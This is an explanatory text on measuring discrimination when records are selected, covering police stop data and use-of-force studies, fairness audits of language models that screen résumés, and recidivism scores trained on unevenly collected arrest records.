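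Looking only at stops can distort a comparison of how often officers use force on white and minority civilians. Suppose officers stop minority civilians on slight suspicion but white civilians only on strong suspicion. The white people in the records will then have aroused more suspicion on average, and officers will use force on them more often for that reason. Being stopped is a collider, a variable with two causes, which here are race and suspicion. Selecting cases by a collider can create an association between its causes even if they were unrelated before.

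### Four kinds of encounter

To find out how large the resulting error can be, Knox and colleagues sort encounters into groups, called principal strata, by what the officer would do with a civilian of either race.

| | Officer would stop a white civilian | Officer would not stop a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Officer would stop a minority civilian | Always stop | Anti-minority stop |
| Officer would not stop a minority civilian | Anti-white stop | Never stop |

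The record of a minority stop doesn't show whether the officer would have stopped a white person in the same circumstances, so minority stops are a mixture, in unknown proportions, of always-stop encounters and anti-minority stops. White stops are a mixture of always-stop encounters and anti-white stops, though Knox and colleagues believe anti-white stops are rare or nonexistent.

Their later writing uses assault to illustrate the always-stop type and jaywalking to illustrate the anti-minority stop. Suppose officers encounter 200 minority civilians and 200 white civilians, and half of the encounters with each group involve an assault and half jaywalking. The officers stop all 200 minority civilians, but only the 100 white civilians in the assault encounters.

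| | Assault | Jaywalking | All recorded stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stops | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Force against minority civilians | 24 | 4 | 28 (14%) |
| White stops | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Force against white civilians | 20 | 0 | 20 (20%) |

If officers had stopped the 100 white jaywalkers, they would have used force on two of them. So at every stop, officers are more likely to use force on a minority civilian than on a white civilian in the same circumstances. Yet officers recorded using force in 14% of minority stops and 20% of white stops, a gap of −6 percentage points.

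The second-stage effect compares the risk of force under the two perceptions of the civilian's race, with the stop held fixed. Being a minority civilian raises that risk by 4 percentage points in the 200 recorded stops that involve an assault and by 2 points in the 100 that involve jaywalking. The average is (200 × 4 + 100 × 2) / 300, or about +3.3 points. The total effect from the encounter onward also includes the effect of perceived race on whether officers make the stop. If all 400 civilians belonged to a minority, officers would use force on 14% of them. If all were white, officers would stop half of them and use force on 20% of that half, or 10% of all 400, so the total effect is +4 points.

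Both groups behave identically in this example, so race is as good as randomly assigned across encounters, but that does not make the comparison of stops valid. If the records noted the offence, a researcher could compare assaults with assaults and find the correct 4 points, but would have no white jaywalkers to compare with the minority ones. Knox and colleagues point out that some police records note violent behaviour. They worry about differences that no field in the records captures, such as an officer's sense of threat at that moment. Officers' written accounts are a poor substitute because officers have legal reasons to distort them.

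### Bounds on the effect

Knox and colleagues do not try to recover the second-stage effect. They consider it hard to interpret, because it asks what an officer would have done if forced to stop someone the officer would have let pass. They estimate effects among people in the stop records that let the stop itself respond to race. Their method needs four assumptions:

- Officers use force only during stops, and the records include every stop.
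- Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian go.
- Force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in anti-minority stops.
- Among encounters with the same recorded features, officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable circumstances.

The second assumption fails if, for example, officers stop a white person in a mostly Black neighbourhood because they suspect a drug purchase. Dropping all stops for suspected drug deals made little difference to the New York results below. Nobody can test the fourth assumption without data on people officers did not stop, and Knox and colleagues do not claim that it holds. They want to show that serious problems remain even if it does.

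The calculation also needs ρ, the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the example, ρ is 0.5. Consider the minority civilians in the records first. Officers used force on 14% of them. Had they been white, officers would have stopped only half of them, and would have used force on 20% of that half, so the rate would have been 10%. The effect on this group is +4 points. In general, it equals the recorded gap plus ρ times the force rate in white stops:

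−6 + 0.5 × 20 = +4

Officers used force on 20% of the white civilians in the records. To know how often they would have used force had these civilians belonged to a minority, a researcher needs the force rate for minority civilians in always-stop encounters. The records give only the 14% average over both kinds of minority stop. By the third assumption, the missing rate is at least 14%. It is at most 28%, the rate if all 28 uses of force happened in the 100 always-stop encounters. For the white civilians, the effect of belonging to a minority is therefore between −6 and +8 percentage points.

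Weighting the two groups by their numbers puts the effect among all stopped people between +0.7 and +5.3 points. The true value in the example is +4. Knox and colleagues call these bounds sharp because narrowing them would require more data or stronger assumptions.

Stop records alone provide almost no information about ρ. Any value from zero to just below one could produce the same records, so the researcher has to get ρ from another source. In the example, the estimated effect on minority civilians is −6 + 20ρ, which is negative if ρ is below 0.3 and positive if it is above.

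### A second look at New York

Knox and colleagues applied the method to a well-known 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer. Part of that study used New York Police Department records of about 5 million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013. Fryer predicted the use of force from race and many controls, including precinct, year, time of day and the civilian's behaviour. The study as a whole found evidence of bias in non-lethal force but none in lethal force.

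The replication closely matched Fryer's published results but also revealed a separate problem. To study serious force, such as a baton or pepper spray, Fryer had dropped every stop in which officers used only milder force. For batons and pepper spray, that removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues put these stops back and counted them as stops without serious force.

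They based their value of ρ on two earlier studies of the same department. By their calculation, results from Gelman, Fagan and Kiss imply that differences in past arrest rates leave 32% of stops of Black civilians unexplained. Goel, Rao and Shroff found that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time for white suspects and 2.5% of the time for Black suspects in similar circumstances. If always-stop encounters turn up such evidence 3.8% of the time for both groups, they can make up at most 2.5/3.8, or 66%, of stops of Black civilians, and at least 34% would be anti-minority stops. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both come from one department's records, and the 32% comes from stops in 1998 and 1999, before the period under study.

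| | Without correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black civilians | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | at least 13.0 |
| Extra cases of pushing to a wall per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 2.4 | at least 26 |
| Uses of force on Black and Hispanic civilians attributable to race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of all force against Black and Hispanic civilians | 10% | 39% |

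Almost all of the change from 10% to 39% comes from ρ. An uncorrected share of 10% means that comparable white civilians faced force at about 90% of the minority rate. The correction adds ρ times this ratio, or 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.29, to the original 0.10. If ρ were 0.1, the corrected share would be 19%. Given the assumptions, the usual method therefore understates discrimination for any ρ above zero, but the size of the error depends on ρ, which comes from outside the data.

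The corrected figures also include force that followed from a discriminatory stop. If an officer would have let a white person walk on, any force against the minority civilian counts as an effect of race, even if the officer would have treated both the same once stopped. The 39% is therefore not evidence that officers are that much rougher with minority civilians they have already stopped. It is the better figure for estimating the harm from discrimination, but not for deciding whether to change training on the use of force or the rules for making stops.

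### The dispute over subset ignorability

A month after the article appeared, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) accused it of a mathematical error. They did so in *Deconstructing Claims of Post-Treatment Bias in Observational Studies of Discrimination*, the first draft of their paper on charging decisions. Knox and colleagues had written that causal quantities "cannot be identified" without certain assumptions. Gaebler and colleagues replied that those assumptions are sufficient for measuring the second-stage effect but not necessary, since subset ignorability and overlap are also enough. They added that the formal results hold whether one person or two make the decisions.

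In August 2020, Knox and colleagues replied to the June draft and to three short notes that Gaebler and colleagues had circulated within days of it. One of the notes corrected a counterexample in which stops did not depend on race. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "necessary" could mislead out of context, and say they meant assumptions for getting informative answers from stop records when suspicion affects both decisions. But they reject subset ignorability as a solution.

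They argue that it is a knife-edge condition, one that holds only if several unrelated numbers happen to balance exactly. Even if race is random across encounters, the mix of encounters in minority stops must have the same average potential for force as the mix in white stops. In one illustration, always-stop encounters make up 2/7 of potential stops, anti-minority stops 4/7 and anti-white stops 1/7. If officers would use force on minority civilians in 100%, 75% and 50% of these encounters respectively, both mixes average 83.3%. A small change in any one of these numbers would normally make the two averages differ.

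If there are no anti-white stops, the condition requires officers to be equally violent in jaywalking and assault encounters. If the groups also differ before the stop in unrecorded ways, the bias from those differences must exactly cancel the bias from selection.

This objection is strong for police use of force but weaker for prosecutors' decisions. Even by the reply's account, the balance follows automatically if race does not affect the stop, if suspicion does not affect the stop, or if suspicion does not affect the later decision. A prosecutor who reads only the file comes close to meeting the last condition. The officer's suspicion can influence the charge only through what the officer wrote, so the balance requires no coincidence if a researcher holds the whole file fixed.

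The later version of the paper by Gaebler and colleagues, retitled *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, omits the accusation of mathematical error from its abstract and uses a different simulation. In the June draft, the simulated prosecutor saw only race and past convictions, so nothing hidden influenced both the arrest and the charge. Knox and colleagues had objected to that omission. The later simulation includes such a factor, the person's behaviour, which the prosecutor knows only from the officer's report.

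Gaebler and colleagues now describe the problem that remains when different people make the two decisions as ordinary omitted-variable bias, which better records can reduce and a sensitivity analysis can assess. They concede that it is difficult to measure discrimination in a single officer's use of force. The August reply came before these changes, so it doesn't address them. On the use of force, the two sides seem to disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both doubt that stop records can isolate the officer's second decision. They still disagree about how often other settings resemble the prosecutor's office.

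The economists James Heckman and Steven Durlauf criticised Fryer's study for not modelling the interaction between police and civilians as a process. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys examined what happens when the assumptions in the 2020 article change. The third assumption, about severity, matters especially for the second-stage effect. Suppose that stops for jaywalking turn violent more often, perhaps because people resent them, and that force follows 34% of jaywalking stops of minority civilians and would follow 32% of such stops of white civilians. With the assault figures unchanged, the gap in the records would be +9 points, while the second-stage effect would still be +3.3. The usual comparison would exaggerate discrimination in the second decision but still understate the total effect, which would be +19 points.

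### Counting the people officers let pass

Estimating the total effect from the encounter onward requires less information about an officer's state of mind than estimating the second-stage effect. For each group, the risk of force per encounter is the share of encounters that lead to a stop multiplied by the share of stops that lead to force. In the example, that is 100% × 14% for minority civilians and 50% × 20% for white civilians, which again gives a difference of 4 points. Besides the stop records, the researcher needs only a count of all encounters with each group. If more features are recorded, the researcher needs that count for each combination of features.

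Knox and colleagues propose getting that count from highway speed cameras. Researchers would take a random sample of passing cars, read the number plates, and match them to records of stops, summonses, searches and force. The footage would also show much of what an officer can see before a stop, such as the car's make, condition and speed. Researchers could then estimate the total effect for searches or tickets, though probably not for shootings, which are too rare to appear in such a sample. They could not estimate the second-stage effect unless they also accounted for the officer's mood and suspicion. The later starting point is easier to study with a prosecutor, but with a single officer the earlier one is easier, as long as someone has counted the encounters.

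Such counts rarely exist. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, reduce what a researcher needs by asking how many times higher the risk of force is for minority civilians, instead of how many points higher. They call this the causal risk ratio:

E[Y(b)] / E[Y(w)] = (force rate in minority stops / force rate in white stops) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian / odds that an encounter does)

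Y(b) is whether officers would use force in an encounter if the civilian belonged to a minority, and Y(w) is whether they would if the civilian were white. The first factor comes from the stop records. The second corrects for selection and doesn't require the overall frequency of stops, which cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. In the example, the first factor is 14/20 = 0.7, which makes minority civilians look safer. The odds that a civilian belongs to a minority are 200 to 100 among stops and 200 to 200 among encounters, so the second factor, their ratio, is 2. Multiplying the two factors gives a causal risk ratio of 1.4, the same as 14% divided by 10%.

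The formula needs the first and fourth assumptions listed above, about complete records and comparable encounters, but not the second or third. If officers are on average more likely to stop minority civilians, the second factor is at least 1, and the uncorrected ratio is a lower bound.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the effect among stopped people can have the opposite sign from the effect among everyone. Suppose 900 encounters involve white civilians and 100 involve minority civilians. In 20% of encounters with either group, officers would stop the civilian only if they belonged to a minority, and in 10% only if they were white. After a stop, officers use force on 11% of minority civilians and 10% of white civilians. Being a minority civilian then raises the risk of force per encounter from 1% to 2.2%. But the records contain 20 minority stops and 90 white stops, and officers would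 have let those 90 people pass had they belonged to a minority. Among the people in the records, being a minority civilian therefore lowers the average risk of force by about 6 percentage points. This reversal is impossible under the assumption that officers never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass as a minority civilian.

### How large is the risk ratio in New York?

Zhao and colleagues used the same New York stop records, limited to Black and white civilians. Nobody had counted encounters, so they took the racial mix from two national surveys. They limited the Current Population Survey, a household survey, to the part of the metropolitan area within New York State. The Police-Public Contact Survey asks people about their dealings with the police, but researchers cannot narrow it to New York.

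| Source for the racial mix of encounters | Estimated risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 1.29 | 1.28 to 1.30 |
| Current Population Survey | 13.6 | 12.8 to 14.3 |
| Police-Public Contact Survey, everyone | 32.3 | 31.3 to 33.3 |
| Police-Public Contact Survey, large metropolitan areas | 16.7 | 15.4 to 18.4 |
| Police-Public Contact Survey, people in vehicles that police stopped | 29.5 | 26.9 to 32.7 |

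The corrected estimates all use the same 1.29, so they differ only because they use different surveys. The correction is a factor of about 10.5 with one survey and 25 with the other. The confidence intervals are narrow because the datasets are large, but they don't include the uncertainty about whether either survey represents the people New York officers see. Knox and colleagues had said they were sceptical of using population figures in place of encounter rates.

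Estimates for single precincts are sensitive to the assumed racial makeup of police encounters. In several precincts, the estimated risk for Black civilians is more than 30 times the risk for white civilians. Most of the precincts with the highest ratios are wealthy areas of Manhattan and Brooklyn with few Black residents, but many people on the street there may live elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues assumed that one encounter in ten involved someone from the city's general population, which is 36.7% Black, counting only Black and white residents. In a precinct where 2% of residents are Black, that assumption raises the presumed Black share of encounters to about 5.5% and cuts the estimated ratio by nearly two thirds.

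The table's estimates also do not adjust for what people were doing when officers saw them. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the effect of race, but consider it highly implausible that it explains the whole difference. In most precincts, Black people make up less than half of the Black and white population but more than half of the stops. This suggests that the uncorrected ratio of 1.29 is too low, but it would be unwise to treat 13.6 or 32.3 as reliable measurements.

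### Systems that log only the cases they act on

Automated systems can produce the same kind of records. A bank's fraud software might score every payment, flag some and freeze the accounts behind the most suspicious. Suppose the log includes only flagged payments, and the software flags customers in group b at lower levels of risk than other customers. Many of those customers will prove harmless and keep their accounts, so the log will show a lower rate of freezing for group b. An auditor could mistake this for lenient treatment, as with the 14% and 20% in the stop records.

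Software is easier to audit than a police officer because the operator can store the score and the inputs behind it. An auditor can then rerun the software on the same inputs with only the group changed. This test doesn't cover the whole decision if a person with other information also takes part. In Barcelona's hiring service, the analyst who sets the search filters also picks the shortlist, so an unwritten idea of a suitable candidate can influence both steps.

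To measure the total effect, the operator also has to keep records of cases the system passed over. A random sample is enough, as in the proposal for speed cameras, if it includes each person's perceived group and the information the system had at the time.

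## Résumé screening by language models

Employers can use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to summarise résumés, score them and recommend whom to interview. An auditor can test such a model with a flip test, running it on a résumé, then again after replacing the name with one that suggests another group.

A flip test measures a controlled direct effect that starts when the file enters the model. Work history, education and everything else in the file stay the same. The auditor observes both Y(b, 1) and Y(w, 1) for the same file, so they don't need to find a similar applicant from the other group or assume subset ignorability or overlap. The average difference over the files that passed an earlier filter is the second-stage effect. If the employer also kept the files that the filter rejected, the auditor can run those too and get the direct effect for all applicants.

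A flip test, like any audit that starts at the model, leaves out what the filter did and any influence that an applicant's perceived group had on the contents of the résumé.

### A model that receives no group signal

An employer can delete names, pronouns and other signs of group membership before the model processes a résumé. If no sign remains, the two runs of a flip test have identical inputs, and only random variation can make the outputs differ. The auditor therefore knows before running the test that the direct effect is zero, whatever process produced the résumés.

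Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist staff for promotion. The model receives each person's latest performance rating, without a name, and shortlists everyone with the top rating. Managers give the top rating to 30% of staff when they perceive them as b, and would give it to 40% if they perceived the same people as w. A flip test on the model finds no effect. If perception is changed from the manager's rating onward, the effect is −10 percentage points, or 100 fewer people shortlisted for every 1,000 staff.

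Deleting the name rarely removes every sign of an applicant's group. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from real job applications. Both a simple statistical model and language models could still predict the applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the rest. A past job or a way of speaking might reveal either one. Redaction also made little difference to the gaps in selection rates between groups.

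If a model ignores names, a name swap would correctly show no effect, but Gaebler and colleagues warn that this gives only "limited assurances". The model could still infer a person's group from other details and use it. An auditor can check for this by trying to predict group from the redacted files. That check doesn't help with the managers' ratings, because the fault is in an earlier decision and the model may be unable to infer anyone's group.

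### What the main audits found

The same study included flip tests on real applications. The researchers obtained applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. They also asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, so the models could generally infer race and gender from the applications.

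The models rated women moderately higher than men with the same file, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause may be post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. This is a hypothesis that the flip tests can't confirm.

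In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. For each candidate, the model decided yes or no on a phone screen.

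GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

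Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. The counts marked "about" in the table are calculated from the reported gaps and totals.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different answers | 1,396 (5.8%) | 3,643 (15.2%) | 547 (2.3%) |
| Only the white-named candidate advanced | 953 | about 1,460 | about 190 |
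| Only the Black-named candidate advanced | 443 | about 2,180 | about 350 |
| Gap in favour of white names | +2.12 points | −3.01 points | −0.67 points |

Llama selected Black-named candidates for phone screens more often overall, but it rejected about 1,460 of them while selecting a white-named candidate with an otherwise identical application. Some of these pairs might also have received different answers with two white names, because a model can respond to the particular name as well as the race it suggests. The overall gap in selection rates is therefore better evidence of a response to race than the number of pairs with different answers.

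The reversal between generations is less certain than the gaps, because the 2023 results come from a single model. GPT-3.5 also favoured non-white applicants in the Texas audit, although that audit used a different version and task. Employers can't safely infer from either audit how a model will treat their applicants.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, honorifics, pronouns, affiliations, languages and descriptive words. For example, a man's version might include "decisive" and a woman's "empathetic". Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions had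 the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

Much of the salary gap comes from the descriptive words. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers gave the male and female versions the same descriptors, so that only the name, honorific and pronouns differed. Using the male name, honorific and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter's role and in one in the expert's role. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. Male-coded descriptors raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role.

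These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that newer models favour women for phone screens. A salary estimate may be closer to a prediction of what employers pay than to a judgement of who deserves an interview.

The size of a direct effect can also depend on the job posting the auditor holds fixed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models the same candidates with different group labels and varied the wording of the postings. Words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, while words such as "supportive" partly reversed the drop. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. A flip test with one posting may therefore miss an effect that appears with another.

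### When one model summarises and another decides

The auditor also has to choose a starting point inside an automated system. Suppose one model condenses each résumé into a summary, and a second model, the judge, decides from the summary whether the applicant passes. Let S(z) be the summary when the résumé has a name from group z, and J(z, s) the decision when the judge registers group z and receives summary s. Holding the summary fixed gives the judge's direct effect on an applicant:

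J(b, s) − J(w, s)

Changing the name on the résumé and letting the summary respond gives the total effect:

J(b, S(b)) − J(w, S(w))

If the judge sees only the summary, and the summary contains no sign of the applicant's group, the direct effect is zero by construction. Any total effect comes from changes in the summary.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested this kind of system with 1,073 synthetic résumés, which they wrote from official American descriptions of job tasks. They gave each résumé eight names, covering four racial groups and two genders. Four models produced nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences describing the applicant's experience and a fourth assessing how that experience matched the job. The researchers instructed the models to leave out sensitive attributes, and 99.6% of the summaries omitted the applicant's first name.

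The factual sentences changed little with the applicant's name, but the assessments changed more, mainly in a small share of extreme cases. When one applicant for a chief executive's job had a name that suggested an Asian woman, a model mentioned "the ability to direct staff". When the name suggested a Black man, the model listed "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" as experience the applicant already had.

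Two judge models then rated applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on the résumé, the full summary or the assessment alone. The table gives flip rates at a pass mark of 6, with summaries by Google's Gemma model. The flip rate is the share of pairs of names for which one version of an applicant passes and the other fails. For example, if three of an applicant's eight versions pass, 3 × 5 = 15 of the 28 possible pairs differ, so the flip rate is 54%.

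| What the judge receives | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé with the name | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Assessment alone | 8.8% | 10.2% |

An auditor who holds the summary fixed and tests only the judge would find no effect, but changing the name before the first model writes the summary leads to different decisions in 4.4% of pairs. Averaging over applicants can hide these changes. Some racial groups consistently scored higher than others when the judges read résumés directly. When the judges read only the assessments, the differences between group averages were negligible, although individual decisions changed more often.

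Much of this may be random instability. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each summary twice with the same name. Of the applicants whose assessments changed sharply with a new name, between 72% and 88% also had sharp changes on a rerun with the same name. The flip rates in the table include these random changes, so they overstate the response to race and gender. Nghiem and colleagues suggest rerunning every file under the same name and sending the unstable cases to a person, which an employer can do without knowing anyone's group.

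### Agents that can request information

Some systems, called agents, can look things up or request documents before they decide, which adds a stage to the pipeline. If an agent requests more evidence from applicants in one group, those applicants face an extra hurdle, even if the agent treats equal files equally when it makes the final decision.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, introduced tests that measure models' requests for more information. They invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage and gave each profile six names, suggesting white, Black and Hispanic men and women. In one version, the model could say it would request one more piece of information before deciding. The full set covers four models and 7,909 decisions.

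The researchers found no statistically detectable difference between groups in the rate of requests for information in any of the three domains. In hiring, Anthropic's Haiku model requested information in 16.7% of runs with Black women's names, 13.3% with Black men's, 10% with white men's and 8.3% with names from each of the other three groups. When the researchers shuffled the group labels within each profile, a spread at least this large appeared 78% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B requested information far more often, in 42% to 50% of hiring runs, but also showed no detectable difference between groups.

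With only 60 runs per group, the test could easily miss a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for Black women's names runs from 9.3% to 28%. The models also received nothing in response to their requests, so the test can't measure how the requested information would have changed the decision. An audit of the total effect from the request onward would need to measure that change.

In four of the 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions the researchers tested, scores differed by group more consistently than chance would explain. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The direction is the same as in the Texas audit, but the differences are much smaller than the random variation between runs.

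Morla and colleagues also corrected a mistake in their first draft, where they had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two runs on identical input. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2.53σ for six draws and 1.13σ for two. The ratio is 2.25 even if group has no effect, yet they had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of disparity. An auditor who compares six versions of a file needs to measure the noise across six reruns.

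### Is changing a name enough?

Most flip tests change little more than a name, and some critics consider this too thin a treatment. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea of detecting discrimination by changing the race of otherwise identical people. The later article by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applies a related argument to perceived race.

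In some studies, Black names led people to form beliefs about a person's social class and criminal record. Holding those beliefs fixed is correct if they are separate from perceiving someone as Black, but it removes part of the treatment if they are part of that perception. Researchers therefore need a theory of what a perception of race includes.

As in the charging example, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard the choice of what to hold fixed as partly moral. A researcher might hold criminal record fixed because it seems fair for an employer to consider it, even though the employer's perception of an applicant's race includes beliefs about criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

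Names carry similar associations for language models. Morla and colleagues found that the social class a model inferred from a name varied with the race the name suggested. The salary study also shows that the size of the effect depends on what counts as gender. The effect is at most about three fifths of the full gap if gender includes only a name, an honorific and pronouns, but it is the whole gap if gender also includes the words people tend to use about men and women.

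Leavitt, who replied that holding all else equal is a choice, defines the alternatives precisely. Let y(z, v) be the average response to a file with race z and other features v. The all-else-equal effect gives both races the same weights, ρ(v):

Σᵥ [y(b, v) − y(w, v)] × ρ(v)

The within-race effect gives each race its own weights, q_b(v) and q_w(v), which might be the shares of each group that have those features:

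Σᵥ y(b, v) × q_b(v) − Σᵥ y(w, v) × q_w(v)

A researcher can also hold some features fixed and let others vary. In a study of police use of force, for example, the civilian's weapon could stay the same while clothing and neighbourhood vary with race.

One experiment can estimate all of these effects. Researchers must randomly assign the file each person reads and include every combination of race and features that receives weight. They usually also make race independent of the other features in the files, but Leavitt shows that valid inference does not require this. Independence leads to the all-else-equal effect only because researchers then take their weights from the experiment's design.

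The two effects led to different conclusions in the Spanish-language campaign experiment because of the weights. Hispanic adults listened to a speech by a politician introduced as either Josh Martin, who was white, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. In the two conditions that Leavitt compares, the speech included two sentences of Spanish, in either an American or a native accent. The weights come from real US House candidates who had advertised in Spanish.

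| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the white candidate (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real white candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Common weight | 48% | 52% |

With the common weights, the effect of being Hispanic is

0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01

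With each group's own weights, it is

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ +0.10

The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate includes zero, and the interval for the second runs from 0.04 to 0.15.

A sceptic could argue that these voters just prefer a native accent, since they rated a white candidate who had one equally highly. Leavitt answers that speaking this way may be part of being a Hispanic candidate. The figures also exclude speeches entirely in English. For those speeches, respondents who perceived the candidate's race as the name and label indicated rated a candidate they saw as Hispanic 0.14 higher, so a preference can appear even when the recording is the same.

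Even if both effects are causal, auditors must still decide which one to measure when testing for disparate treatment. A race-blind model has an all-else-equal effect of zero, but its within-race effect can be large if it responds to features that are more common in one group. In American law, such a within-race effect looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

### Varying the attributes or starting earlier

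Letting attributes vary with race is like starting the audit earlier in the pipeline, because in both cases the contents of the file can change along with the name. Leavitt's framework covers a single decision, so this comparison with a pipeline is an inference from the definitions.

Suppose a blind model gives any applicant a 40% chance of reaching the shortlist if the file shows no gap in employment, and a 20% chance if it shows one. Half of the files from group b show a gap, compared with 20% of those from group w. The all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is

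(0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20) − (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20) = 30 − 36 = −6 percentage points

Now suppose that some of the gaps are errors by the software that extracts dates from résumés, and that this software responds to names. It records a gap for 50% of applicants in group b, but would record one for only 40% of the same people if it registered them as w. For these applicants, an audit that starts at the extraction software finds an effect of

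(0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20) − (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20) = 30 − 32 = −2 percentage points

The remaining 4 points come from differences that existed before the software processed the files, such as time out of work. The within-race effect includes these points because it compares the typical files of two groups, regardless of why the files differ. The effect measured from the earlier start compares the same people under two perceptions, so it includes only changes that the perception causes from that stage onward.

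An auditor can calculate the within-race effect from the model's responses and the share of each group with a gap. To start earlier, the auditor has to find out what the extraction software would have done with the same résumés under other names. An earlier start can also include people a filter would have dropped, while the within-race effect covers only the files the auditor gives weight to.

When a blind model screens each group's actual files, the within-race effect equals the raw gap in selection rates, here 30% against 36%. An employer could get that number from an ordinary impact analysis, but would have to start the audit at the earlier point to learn that its own software caused 2 of the 6 percentage points.

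## Recidivism scores and transplant lists built on selected data

American courts use recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence. Developers build these scores by fitting a model to the records of past defendants. Those records depend on where police patrolled and whom they arrested, so uneven policing can raise a defendant's score even if no officer treated that defendant unfairly.

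Data collection can carry a disparity into a decision in three ways:

- **The person's own record.** Heavy policing of a defendant's street may have given them more prior arrests than someone elsewhere who behaved the same way.
- **Other people's records.** The model learned from past defendants how much weight to give to a neighbourhood or a prior arrest, and those weights depend on how the police treated those defendants.
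- **Missing people.** If a judge detained a past defendant, the developer can't know whether that person would have reoffended, and may leave them out.

The audited defendant passed through only one of these, the making of their own record. An auditor can include it by moving the starting point back to the defendant's earlier arrests, but the model would still be the one the developer trained on other people's records. To find out what those records contributed, the auditor needs a retraining comparison, which compares the model's decisions with those it would make if the developer had trained it on differently collected data.

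*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides such a system into a "trainer", the procedure that produces a screening rule, and a "screener", the rule itself. Flip tests change the inputs to the screener, while a retraining comparison changes the inputs to the trainer.

### Two neighbourhoods with the same behaviour

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 past defendants live in a heavily policed neighbourhood and 1,000 in a lightly policed one. In each group, 20% reoffend. A developer trains a model whose only input is the neighbourhood, and the court flags anyone with a score of 7% or more as high risk.

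| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 800 Black, 200 white | 200 Black, 800 white |
| Reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Reoffending that police detect | 50% | 25% |
| Recorded reoffending, and so the score | 10% | 5% |
| Flagged | Everyone | No one |

If new defendants live in the same places, the court flags 80% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, although the two groups behave identically. Changing only a defendant's race doesn't change whether the court flags them, because the model doesn't use race.

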